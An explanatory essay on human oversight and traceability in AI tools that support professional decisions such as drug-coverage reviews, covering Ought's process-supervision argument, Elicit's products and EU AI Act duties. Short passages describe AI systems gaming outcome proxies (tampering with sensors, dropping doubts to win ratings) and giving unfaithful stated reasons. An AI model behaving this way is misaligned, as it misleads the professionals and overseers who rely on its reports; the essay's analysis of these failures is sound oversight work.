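# Human oversight and traceability in AI tools for professional decisions

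## What human oversight and traceability mean in a professional's AI tool

Human oversight is people's ability to understand, monitor, correct, override and stop an AI system. Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to the sources, steps, settings and people that produced it. Engineers and researchers worked on both ideas in aviation, weapons control and software development before anyone applied them to AI tools that read documents and write summaries.

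Human oversight and traceability matter because a doctor, lawyer, auditor or research analyst who signs a decision is responsible for all of it, including the AI tool's work and any errors in it, such as a missed document or a misread number. The person signing needs to be able to find out what the tool did while there is still time to change it, and colleagues may need to find out later.

### An invented case: paying for a heart drug

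This part uses an invented case. A manufacturer asks a public health insurer to cover a new tablet for chronic heart failure. A committee at the insurer decides which drugs to cover, and its analyst has an AI tool that finds clinical trials, screens out the irrelevant ones, extracts the results and writes a summary. She asks the tool whether the tablet keeps patients out of hospital better than standard care, and by how much.

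Suppose first that the tool returns a black-box output, a finished answer without a usable view of how the tool produced it. The two-page answer states that eight trials show a 24% reduction in hospital admissions, and it recommends coverage. The analyst can accept the answer, reject it or redo the whole review by hand.

Now suppose the tool is an inspectable workflow, which divides the task into steps whose inputs, rules and outputs the user can see and change. The search step lists the databases, the search terms and the 1,412 records they returned. The screening step shows the inclusion rules, with a decision and a reason for each record. The extraction step fills a table with one row per trial, and every number in it has a source link to the exact passage, table or figure that the tool offers as support. The final step shows how the tool combined the eight results and drafted the summary.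 After screening, and again after extraction, the work stops at a checkpoint until the analyst accepts, edits or rejects that step's output.

At the second checkpoint she follows the link for the largest trial, which will carry about a third of the weight in the combined result. The tool has entered the 38% reduction for a subgroup of patients with severe disease instead of the 17% reduction for all patients. She corrects the cell and accepts the table. The final step then gives a combined reduction of about 17%, instead of the 24% that the wrong figure would have produced. The black-box answer contains the same error, but nothing in it shows where the error is.

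The case makes the workflow look a little better than it is, because the analyst opened the right link. She was reasonably likely to do so with eight trials, but might not have with eighty.

England has a real counterpart to this committee in the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* (last reviewed in August 2024) asks for "a capable and informed human in the loop" when AI helps to produce the evidence. The organisation that submits the evidence must declare its use of AI, explain the choice of method and report the human input, and it remains accountable for the content. NICE's *GenAI best practice principles* (2025) apply the same accountability rule to economic models that use generative AI. NICE is still developing a fuller framework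 for AI methods in evidence.

*ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for evidence reviews done with AI, is clearer about what the human should be told. It focuses on whether AI's influence on the selection, interpretation and synthesis of evidence stays transparent and auditable. Influence on selection is the hardest to see in a polished summary. In the invented case, the two-page answer describes eight trials without accounting for the other 1,404 records.

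### Approval, monitoring and later review

People can oversee a tool before its output takes effect, while it runs, or after the event. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the term more widely, to people who give feedback or label data as well as people who authorise actions. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a stricter test, under which a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They compare the person to a gate. The analyst's two checkpoints and the committee's vote are gates in this sense.

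In the same comparison, someone who monitors a running process is a switch, because the process goes ahead by default and the person can stop or redirect it. In the invented case, an information specialist watches the screening, sees the tool reject nearly every record from one database, and halts the run. The two arrangements can look almost alike on a screen, but a tool with a gate waits for a click on "approve", while a tool with a switch proceeds after sixty seconds unless somebody objects, even if the specialist is away.

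In later review, people check logs or samples of finished work. In the project behind *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. A check counts as later review only if it comes after the output has taken effect. If the insurer holds a batch of draft assessments for a week until someone checks them, the check still comes before any of them takes effect, so Baum and Laux class it with real-time intervention. Once the insurer has announced its decision, a review can improve the next assessment and may lead the committee to reopen this one, but it comes too late to prevent the error.

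According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest arrangement, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume rises. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which declines over time. People who review only aggregate performance can cover many cases but notice harm to an individual late. The book recommends combining these arrangements according to the stakes. The insurer could require approval wherever an error would change the funding decision, monitor the bulk screening, and periodically review a sample of closed files.

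An approval gate alone provides limited oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when risks require it, and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. To monitor successfully, the overseer must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill and an action that is feasible at that moment. The paper's radiology example divides oversight among a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a clinical safety officer who watches the tool's performance for drift, and a compliance officer who can require retraining.

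Baum and Laux define oversight more strictly. They place the overseer's role outside the decision process, so a person who clicks "approve" on everything without judgement is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. They accept that one person can both take part in a decision and oversee it, but warn that this invites conflicts of interest and bias. Many professionals will have to do both anyway, because the analyst who runs the tool is often the only person with the time and knowledge to check it. That is a reason to give the later review to somebody else.

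### What a trace connects

Engineering standards define traceability broadly. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) compares several of them. One, the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, concerns how far people can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. Under another, from the US standards body NIST, a security-relevant action should be traceable to the entity on whose behalf it takes place. For a professional's tool, it is useful to distinguish three kinds of trace by what they connect.

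A trace takes the analyst from a claim, "38%", to its source, the table in the trial report. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026), written for humanities researchers who work from documents and archives, recommends that a trace include the edition, a locator such as a page number, and the fragment of evidence itself. If the system finds no evidence, it should display an explicit marker and leave the gap unfilled.

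A claim can be wrong even when it is correctly linked to its source. The 38% did appear in the trial report. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) describes the same limit in automated job interviews. A procedure checked whether the excerpts cited for each assessment appeared in the candidate's answer. It marked only six of 648 assessments as unverifiable or as having only contextual support, and it reduced disagreements with the reference judgements from nine to eight. Most of the excerpts passed the text match, but this did not show whether they justified the assessment.

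Tracing a result to its processing steps means following the combined figure back through the calculation, the extraction table, the screening decisions and the search. This depends on provenance, which is structured information about where a result came from and what people and software did to it. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades such records on a scale from T0 to T4. T0 means no record. T3 requires full logs, model versions, dates, intermediate drafts and relevant settings, and at T4 an outsider can verify the provenance independently. According to the proposal, a traceable process can still produce poor text.

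The steps are often split between companies. One may supply the trial database, another the language model and a third the tool. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises work by Singh, Cobbe and Norval, who call tracing data across such boundaries "decision provenance" and argue that inspecting the model alone is too narrow for accountability. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of AI personalisation, distinguishes between tracing a claim to its source and tracing the reasoning that led from the source to an interpretation. The insurer's summary might call the tablet "suitable for older patients" although no single trial contains that statement. The analyst then needs to see which results the tool combined and what it assumed.

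An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which another person can reconstruct how a decision was made. It should record people's actions as well as the machine's, including who accepted the list of trials, who changed 38 to 17, and who voted. But a name in the record may not be enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses the "responsibility gap" that autonomous weapons might create. Its tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for its behaviour. A junior employee might be logged as approving every step without meeting that condition.

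### Each property without the others

Buyers and builders easily take one of these properties as proof of the rest. The invented insurer could have almost any combination of them:

| What happens | A person approves first | Claim to source | Result to steps | Decision to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chair reads and signs the two-page black-box answer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The tool records every source and step, then updates the coverage list overnight; nobody watches and nobody owns the decision | No | Yes | Yes | No |
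| Someone on a shared login approves a summary with page references; the tool keeps no record of its search or screening | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The tool logs its steps but not its sources, and acts unattended; a named director answers for the result | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The chair in the first row has full authority but almost nothing to check. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, discuss a similar position in survey research, where an AI interviewer rewords questions and chooses follow-ups during the interview. They argue that final sign-off gives little assurance if the researcher cannot assess how the evidence was produced. They want researchers to keep and inspect a record of the path the interviews took. They count competence, time, information and authority as conditions of meaningful oversight, though a trace supplies only the information.

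In the second row, the log may be flawless and could show a year later exactly how a wrong figure reached the coverage list, but it did not stop the figure from getting there. For this reason, *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), which maps 262 papers on the validation of AI agents, treats human oversight and legible evidence as separate design problems. A tool can have a good override button without keeping an audit record, and a formally complete log may be useless to someone who has to decide in real time.

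Their hypothetical industrial example shows the reverse failure. An operator accepts an AI suggestion while commissioning an industrial drive. The log does not link the suggestion to the version of the machine data it was based on, so an auditor cannot reconstruct why the action went ahead, even though a human was in the loop.

### Automation bias and faithfulness

A reviewer who has the authority to intervene and a full set of links can still make mistakes because of automation bias. This is the tendency, without enough checking, to follow an automated recommendation or overlook problems the system missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists, despite their training, became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

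Faithfulness is the degree to which a displayed explanation or citation reflects what produced the answer. Suppose the insurer's tool excludes a trial published in Portuguese and gives the reason "too few patients". The analyst then submits an English translation of the same record, with the same number of patients, and the tool includes it. The stated reason was plausible, but the record's language made the difference. A reviewer who checked the reason against the trial would have missed this, because the trial was small.

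### Explaining the model and exposing the workflow

Some writers use "traceability" more narrowly, to mean an account of what happened inside the model. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), which proposes a safety framework for Britain's health service, defines it as the ability to reconstruct how a model reaches an output and which features influence it. The framework relies on methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. It treats their results as corroborating rather than conclusive evidence, because they may be incomplete or may not accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

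An inspectable workflow shows the process around the model. In the insurer's case, a model explanation might show that the word "randomised" weighed heavily in the decision to include a trial, while the workflow might show that the search never covered one of the main trial databases. No explanation of the screening model would reveal that omission, because the model never received the missing records.

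Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken (2025), in *MATCH*, observe that explanations of individual models leave the surrounding system opaque. Their framework represents the system as a chain of blocks. In their loan-approval example, these include the dataset, three neural networks, a component that combines the networks' predictions and a rule guard. Users can inspect the blocks and change some of them, and can also attach a LIME or SHAP explanation to a particular model. The developers decide which parts of the code to expose and how to arrange them, so a buyer still has to ask whether the diagram of the system leaves anything out.

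Seeing the steps of a workflow does not show how the model reached its result either. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for building document-evaluation workflows, gives reviewers a table with a justification for every criterion, excerpts from the document and links to the relevant policy clauses. A reviewer can check the excerpts and clauses against the originals. The justification is harder to check, because it may be correct without being the reason the model reached its result. When the analyst at the insurer reads why the tool rejected a trial, she can likewise check the rejection against the trial report and the inclusion rules, and overrule it, without knowing how the model produced it.

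## Why some developers build workflows that users can inspect and change

An inspectable workflow is harder to build than a tool that returns a finished answer, and it takes more effort to use. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, made a detailed case for building one anyway in a 2022 post called *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. At the time, Ought was developing Elicit, an AI research assistant that later became a separate company. Elicit now sells to large drug companies, so its products show how far a business with paying customers has followed that argument.

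### Ought's argument

Ought places AI systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Developers build process-based systems from understandable steps and supervise each step, whereas they optimise outcome-based systems end to end on the quality of the final result. For example, a developer could build an outcome-based question-answering tool by training one neural network to turn questions into answers. A process-based version would use separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant extracts and condense a long answer, each trained on human demonstrations or feedback for that one job. Developers can also mix the two, for instance by keeping the separate steps but letting the system learn whichever queries lead to highly rated answers.

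The argument starts from a shortage of data for developers who train AI on outcomes. For many important questions, the outcomes arrive too late or cost too much to collect. Ought gives the long-term consequences of vaccines as an example, along with policy and institutional planning. It is much easier to get data on whether people keep watching videos, or whether a short conversation changed someone's mind. Developers who depend on outcome data will therefore improve AI at holding attention and persuading people sooner than at planning. The insurer in the heart drug case has the same problem. It might need years of hospital records to learn whether it was right to cover the tablet, and even then it couldn't see what would have happened otherwise.

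Systems can also game outcome measures. Nobody can specify everything they want from a system, so developers optimise for a proxy that measures whether results seem good. For a capable enough system, raising the score some other way may be easier than doing the job well. Ought was mostly worried about powerful future systems that might tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions to get a high score, but a professional's tool could game its proxy in more ordinary ways. If the insurer's tool learned from user ratings, and users liked confident two-page summaries, it would learn to leave out doubts.

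When outcomes are missing or unreliable, people can still judge whether each part of a system suits its job. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood. Archaeologists can't go back to check the age of the first stone tools, but they can estimate the age of the surrounding sediment from minerals that preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field when the sediment was laid down.

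Ought applies the same reasoning to a literature review by someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. They first define the question, including which kind of iron, which benefits they hope for and how they will decide. They then search for candidate papers. For each study, they check whether it addresses the question in people like them, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. They discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest. If none remain, they relax the question and search again. Ought says this is far from a great process, but a reader who thinks it wrong to exclude every observational study can change that rule and keep the rest.

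Labelling a system's parts is not enough to let users inspect how it works. Ought's counterexample is MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. It has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how a move changes it, and one that estimates its value and suggests moves. Although the networks appear to have separate jobs, MuZero's developers trained them together to maximise reward, so the network that predicts the effects of moves doesn't have to contain anything a person would recognise as a model of the game.

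Ought was writing mainly about how developers should build and train systems, which is a separate matter from giving users an "edit" button. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates that kind of supervision with an interface in which people rate each step of a solution, so that sound reasoning earns credit even when the final answer is wrong. A developer could train a model that way and hide every step from the customer. A tool can also show its steps while the models inside them remain opaque. Elicit, for example, put Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, into its product in November 2025 (Elicit, 2026). Ought had allowed for this by accepting that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent. The case for letting users change the steps also has to assume that users know something the developer doesn't.

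### Rudin's earlier case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made a related argument in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She objected to the practice of building an opaque model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. Her reasoning was that if the second model matched the first in every case, nobody would need the first, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which.

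Rudin also argued that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, at least where the data consists of meaningful, well-structured features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. On data from Broward County in Florida, a short list of rules using only age, sex and number of prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did. A defendant could check those rules by hand. Rudin pointed out that companies can profit from keeping a model secret while other people are harmed by its mistakes.

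Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested both parts of this in *It's Just Not That Simple*, using two public-policy problems. They measured whether people could predict a model's output or name its most important feature, and how well people thought they understood the model. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin. However, people understood the supposedly interpretable models no better than the black boxes, and the researchers suggest that extra information about a model may confuse users.

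Nobody has a three-rule model that can replace a language model for reading trial reports. Ought's approach accepts an opaque model and makes the steps around it readable. This is a weaker requirement than Rudin's, but developers can meet it for this kind of work.

### What happened to user control at Elicit

In October 2023 Elicit wrote that it favoured transparent systems made of bounded components over large black-box models. It wanted users to learn from its product that they could demand transparency and control.

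Elicit's products in early 2025 let users inspect and change the AI's work. Elicit introduced Reports, which searched for papers, screened them, extracted data and wrote an overview. Users could edit every intermediate step, including which papers the report covered and what information it summarised, and each claim came with an exact quotation from its source. Systematic Review, a longer workflow for formal evidence reviews, let users test their screening criteria on a small sample of papers first. They could edit or override the AI's suggestions, enter their own, and go back to change any earlier step.

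In December 2025 Elicit released a trial version of its Research Agent, which plans a task and carries out the steps itself. Elicit (2025) explained that many customers' questions needed regulatory filings, press releases and product labels as well as academic papers, and that customers wanted to follow up on what they found. The announcement contrasted this with being forced into "a rigid, linear process". That is a fair complaint about fixed workflows, although a fixed order of steps also makes a review easy to check. According to Elicit's *A more powerful Research Agent, with updated usage limits*, by June 2026 the agent's tasks varied so much in size that the company stopped setting limits by number of workflows and gave each customer a monthly pool of usage.

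Elicit launched the full Research Agent in August 2026 and promised "transparency by default", with citations for individual sentences. The product page, *Research Agent*, says that the agent shows how it plans, searches and reviews evidence, and that every claim links to the supporting passage, table or figure.

Elicit's help article describes no step at which users edit the agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Users first write the question and set the level of effort. They can also name a collection of papers to use, and may answer some clarifying questions. The agent then draws up a plan and executes it while they watch or do something else. It may split the job among up to ten sub-agents, each with a session that users can open. Afterwards, users can check citations, ask for changes or start a new analysis.

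In the 2025 workflow, the analyst with the heart drug could find the wrong 38% in the extraction table and fix it before anyone wrote a summary. With the agent, she would more likely find it by clicking a citation in a finished report. She could ask for a correction, but she would also need to make sure that the combined figure and the recommendation had changed with it. Running the question again may not resolve this, because Elicit warns in its help centre that the same question can return different results.

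Elicit later gave users back some control. In *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*, published at the end of August, it introduced Skills, reusable procedures that a team can write for the agent to specify, for example, which sources to check and what evidence to prioritise. Teams on the two most expensive plans can also edit the agent's documents and tables directly. The system logs each edit under the name of the person who made it, according to Elicit's *Collaborate in a shared Research Agent session*. A Skill lets an expert set the method in advance, but she still has to check whether the agent followed it.

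On 30 September 2026, Elicit moved its separate tools for finding papers and extracting data into its agent, according to its change log. The same update added Routines, scheduled research that runs without the user after she approves it once. The step-by-step workflow is still available in Systematic Review, where Elicit directs users who need "a high degree of rigorous control". Elicit's *Systematic Literature Reviews* confirms that users can still edit or add screening criteria there. Because only this part of the product still offers full control, a buyer needs to know which part staff will use.

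AWS, Amazon's cloud computing company, lets users of its Amazon Quick research tool review and revise the research plan, and keeps a history of the revisions. A user could notice that the plan leaves out a trial database while the omission is still easy to fix. Reviewing the plan would not catch a misread number, because the tool hasn't read any sources yet. In *Six tips for getting started with Deep Research*, the publisher Elsevier describes its own report-writing feature as designed to reinforce the researcher's judgement, not replace it. This is a statement of intent, so a buyer should ask which steps the researcher can change.

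### The BioDecisionBench result

Elicit announced the agent with a result from BioDecisionBench, a benchmark the company built itself. The agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations for a decision, while Claude Opus 5 Max, Anthropic's model at its highest effort setting, covered 68.8%. Elicit's longer write-up, *BioDecisionBench*, gives 76.6% and 68.7%.

The benchmark has 40 tasks, which Elicit and pharmaceutical specialists derived from 26 cases of faulty reasoning in the life sciences. One task concerns the timing of cancer immunotherapy. A 2021 study found that patients who received treatment earlier in the day lived longer, and researchers planned at least 13 randomised trials to follow it up. The task is to write a memo on whether to change scheduling or fund a trial, and the scoring guide lists 31 points that a good answer should cover. Elicit's agent found two problems that Claude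 missed. The effect vanished when the cut-off for "early" moved from 3:48 to 3:18 in the afternoon, and patients who lived near the hospital tended to get earlier slots and had easier access to care in general.

Elicit ran most tools three times on each task, and three AI models scored the answers, including Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the tools tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.3%, and three specialised science agents scored between 45.6% and 48.6%. On identical tasks, Elicit's agent did better than Claude in 70.6% of comparisons and worse in 15.6%.

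The lead is large enough to be interesting, but Elicit chose the cases, helped write the scoring guides and ran the comparison. As of August, it had not published the benchmark. Elicit also writes in its change log that its models "are trained on BioDecisionBench", but in its launch announcement it says that it trained the software around the models to avoid reasoning mistakes. If the models practised on the test tasks, the score is weak evidence of how they would do on new ones. An outside group could settle this by testing them on new cases.

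Elicit attributes the advantage to a loop in which one model writes an answer, another criticises it using guidance on common reasoning errors, and the first rewrites it. Without the loop, Elicit's system had no lead over others in preliminary results. This is some evidence for Ought's view that a better process gives better answers, but not for user control, because no user took part. Coverage also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a memo can mention 24 of 31 problems and still give too little emphasis to the one that should decide the matter.

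The loop also reflects a change in who does the supervising. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an April update to investors, describes the company's technical aim as making hard-to-verify tasks easier to verify. The company expects more of that work to consist of making tasks easier for the model to verify. This is consistent with Ought's 2022 post, which already allowed for components that other trusted systems check. But a customer who hears "process supervision" may assume that a person does the supervising.

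### Four motives for showing the steps

Developers give several reasons for exposing a workflow, and these reasons call for different products. A developer who cares only about accuracy doesn't need to show users the workflow, because a loop of criticism and rewriting works just as well when hidden. Elicit has also claimed better quality for its visible workflow. In 2025 it asked 17 researchers with doctoral-level training to compare reports on 29 questions in their own fields, and said they rated its Reports significantly better than those from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. Elicit announced this result before publishing the full methodology. The study also compared whole products, so it can't show whether the editable steps made a difference.

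Editing matters most if the users are experts. Elicit observes that much research expertise lies in the process of knowing which sources to check and what to ask of them. The company chose professional researchers as its first users, and James Brady, writing for Elicit, considers them relatively immune to doing one-sided research by accident because they care so much about reasoning carefully. That may be optimistic, given that a wrong AI answer misled trained dermatologists in the 2020 study. *The reasoning problem*, an article in the pharmaceutical trade publication pharmaphorum, adds that scientists who have made a type of judgement for decades often struggle to put it into words. They may find it easier to correct a particular row than to write the rule that would have got it right, which is a reason to let them do both.

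Someone who must defend a decision later needs a record of how it was made more than the ability to edit it. The pharmaphorum article argues that written reasoning is no use if nobody can inspect it, trace it to its sources or audit it when a decision is challenged. In May 2026 Elicit rebuilt Systematic Review around PRISMA 2020, a reporting guideline under which reviewers document their searches and their reasons for excluding studies. The company argued that nobody can add this documentation to a finished output, because it depends on the process that produced the output. That is right about the searches and exclusions, which have to be recorded as they happen. It is less certain for the reasons a model gives, which may not reflect how it reached its answer even when the tool records them on time.

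Elicit also has a commercial reason to keep its step-by-step workflow while the rest of the product becomes an agent. Its investor update says that high-stakes decisions tend to occur in highly regulated settings with strong requirements for transparency, logging and security, and reports agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest drug companies. Customers on the Enterprise plan got the PRISMA features first.

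A regulated client's interests can still differ from the public's. Elicit's main market is health economics, where drug companies estimate whether a treatment is worth its price, and Elicit admits in the same update that this work is significantly about persuading authorities. In the invented case, the manufacturer might use an inspectable workflow to try several sets of inclusion rules, then send the insurer only the most favourable version, with every step of that version open to inspection. Elicit suggests that also helping regulators would partly address this by creating competition for higher standards of reasoning. The insurer's analyst could at least ask for the record of the versions the manufacturer abandoned.

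### Whether such systems can compete

The main objection, which Ought conceded, is that computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, but end-to-end systems replaced them because they performed much better. AI researchers call this pattern the "bitter lesson", after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, an essay on using AI to improve reasoning, describes the bitter lesson and commercial interests as forces that can overwhelm projects of this kind.

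Elicit's own benchmark gives the objection some support, since the two general-purpose systems beat the three specialised science agents by about 18 to 23 points. One of those agents, Claude Science, was running an older Claude model, so the gap may be due more to the models than to the structure around them. Elicit's agent shows that added structure can still help a strong model. It is unknown whether structure will help the next model as much, and a developer who builds a workflow around the weaknesses of today's models may have to rebuild it every year.

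A developer who wants a performance score also needs something to measure. The questions that concerned Ought have no timely outcomes, so the developer has to construct a proxy, such as BioDecisionBench. BioDecisionBench rewards good reasoning, which makes it a better proxy than user ratings, but training on it would still mean optimising for a final score. The commercial temptation to optimise for scores is clear in the investor update, where Elicit remarks that organisations like to buy things with clean, measurable payoffs.

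Ought had hoped that process-based systems might resist this pressure by themselves. In Ought's account, someone might propose a change to a component that improves the overall score but makes the component's role harder to understand. Another part of the system would evaluate the proposal and reject it, because every component must keep a role that makes sense independently of the overall objective. Ought admitted that this protection was narrow. It also expected that an outcome-based design, once established, would be harder to abandon than a process-based one.

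A commenter on the post asked why the people maintaining a system would add such a rule when they would face strong pressure to optimise for the outcome. The commenter thought modular systems might win on cost instead. For example, a company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, but joining a general vision network to a general action network would probably be cheaper, because many other products could share the cost of training them. A second commenter replied that maintainers have their own reason to care about process, because a system optimised only on the outcomes in its training data, without any insight into how it produces them, may fail when conditions change. Both arguments seem stronger than Ought's original mechanism because they depend on what a developer stands to gain or lose, but neither gives the developer a reason to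 let customers see or edit anything.

Even a system that stays modular may be too big to understand. Elicit's Systematic Review can screen up to 40,000 papers, and Elicit says it records an exclusion reason and supporting quotations for the decisions. At ten seconds a decision, a reviewer would need about 111 hours to read them all. She will read a sample instead, so she depends on how well it was chosen.

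Some errors can't be found by checking each step separately. Elicit's help article mentions that several publications may report on the same participants. If two of the insurer's eight trial reports described the same patients, each row of the extraction table could be accurate and have a working link to a correct figure, but the combined result would still count those patients twice. The analyst would have to compare the rows to catch this, and she would only do that if she knew to look for duplicates or if the workflow had a step for it.

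## What laws and professional rules ask of the human reviewer

Laws and professional rules set three kinds of general duty and seldom specify details such as whether the analyst should look for patients who appear in two trial reports. A capable-overseer rule requires an organisation to put someone in charge of a tool who can understand it, override it and stop it. A reviewable-basis rule depends on whether the tool shows a professional enough to judge its recommendation for herself. A responsibility rule makes the professional answerable for the work, whatever tool she used. Some decisions come under all three, and many come only under a responsibility rule.

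### Starting with the decision

A vendor can't say whether its tool complies with the law without knowing what decision it will be used for, because the same software may face strict rules in one use and almost none in another. The buyer should first write down what the decision is, whom it affects, which country's law applies, how quickly someone has to act and who signs. The buyer should then read how the provider describes the tool's purpose in its manual and marketing, since European and American regulators both classify software largely by intended purpose. It makes sense to compare features after that.

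The rules that apply to a tool depend partly on the decision it supports. In the invented case, the committee decides whether the insurer should pay for the heart tablet at all. If the insurer were in the European Union (EU), its evidence tool would probably fall outside Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, because the tool assesses a drug and not a person. If the insurer bought a second tool to judge whether a particular patient qualifies for the tablet, the Act's capable-overseer rule would probably apply, because Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for healthcare. A hospital doctor might use a third tool that recommends the tablet for her patient. In the US, whether that tool counted as a medical device would depend partly on whether she could review the basis of the recommendation.

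Annex III of the EU AI Act covers tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but generally not a law firm's research tools. The firm's lawyers are still responsible for what they file.

### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

The AI Act splits the duty of human oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or both.

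As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each output. Article 14 requires this for only one class of system, remote biometric identification, which can pick a person out of a crowd by face. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, a provider could in principle comply by using what Baum and Laux call a switch, where the process goes ahead unless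 someone stops it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

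For the tool that judges patients' eligibility, the insurer would therefore need a reviewer who can overturn a refusal without asking permission from the manager who bought the tool. That list also includes "support", which a well-trained reviewer with full authority arguably lacks if they have 200 files to review a day.

The Act does less to ensure that oversight works. A provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and might claim to have done so with a warning in the manual. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that people trust accurate systems more and then miss more of their failures, so better systems become harder to supervise. Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, so the post goes too far in claiming that the article doesn't acknowledge such problems. Its complaint that the article doesn't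 seriously address them is fair, since Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer should catch.

Technical standards might eventually fill in some of the detail. The Act presumes that a system complies if it conforms to an official "harmonised" standard. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. The standards bodies were still working on the rest.

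### Why a human reviewer doesn't remove high-risk status

An AI tool can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, according to draft guidelines the Commission published on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). Vendors sometimes argue otherwise, but the Commission reasons that a reviewer can't change the purpose the provider intends for the system. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises it, high-risk systems must have human oversight, so having it can't exempt a system from the category.

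Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system in an Annex III area may be exempt from high-risk status if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The kind of human involvement can help show that an exception applies. But the Commission reads the exceptions narrowly, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasons and register the system.

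The exceptions are narrow. In the draft's recruitment example, a tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications may count as performing a narrow procedural task, but it doesn't if it works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the job.

According to Arthur Cox, under the draft the Commission would treat several AI systems as one if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. This includes agents that coordinate their actions. Companies that sell inspectable workflows therefore couldn't claim the exception for preparatory work simply by dividing a high-risk system into steps that sound preparatory, such as searching, extracting and summarising, even though the division makes the task easier to inspect.

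Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot rely on a clause in its terms of service that excludes high-risk uses if its marketing promotes them. An organisation that puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use may also take on a provider's duties without intending to. Data Protection Report notes that the Commission would class systems that rank external lawyers on measures such as reliability as high-risk. A company's legal department that set up a general chatbot to do this might therefore become the provider of a high-risk system.

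All of this comes from draft guidelines. The consultation closed in July 2026, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, found no formal date for adoption, but the software vendor Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), reports that the Commission promised to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A buyer who has to classify a tool now should record the reasons, so that a colleague can check them against the final text.

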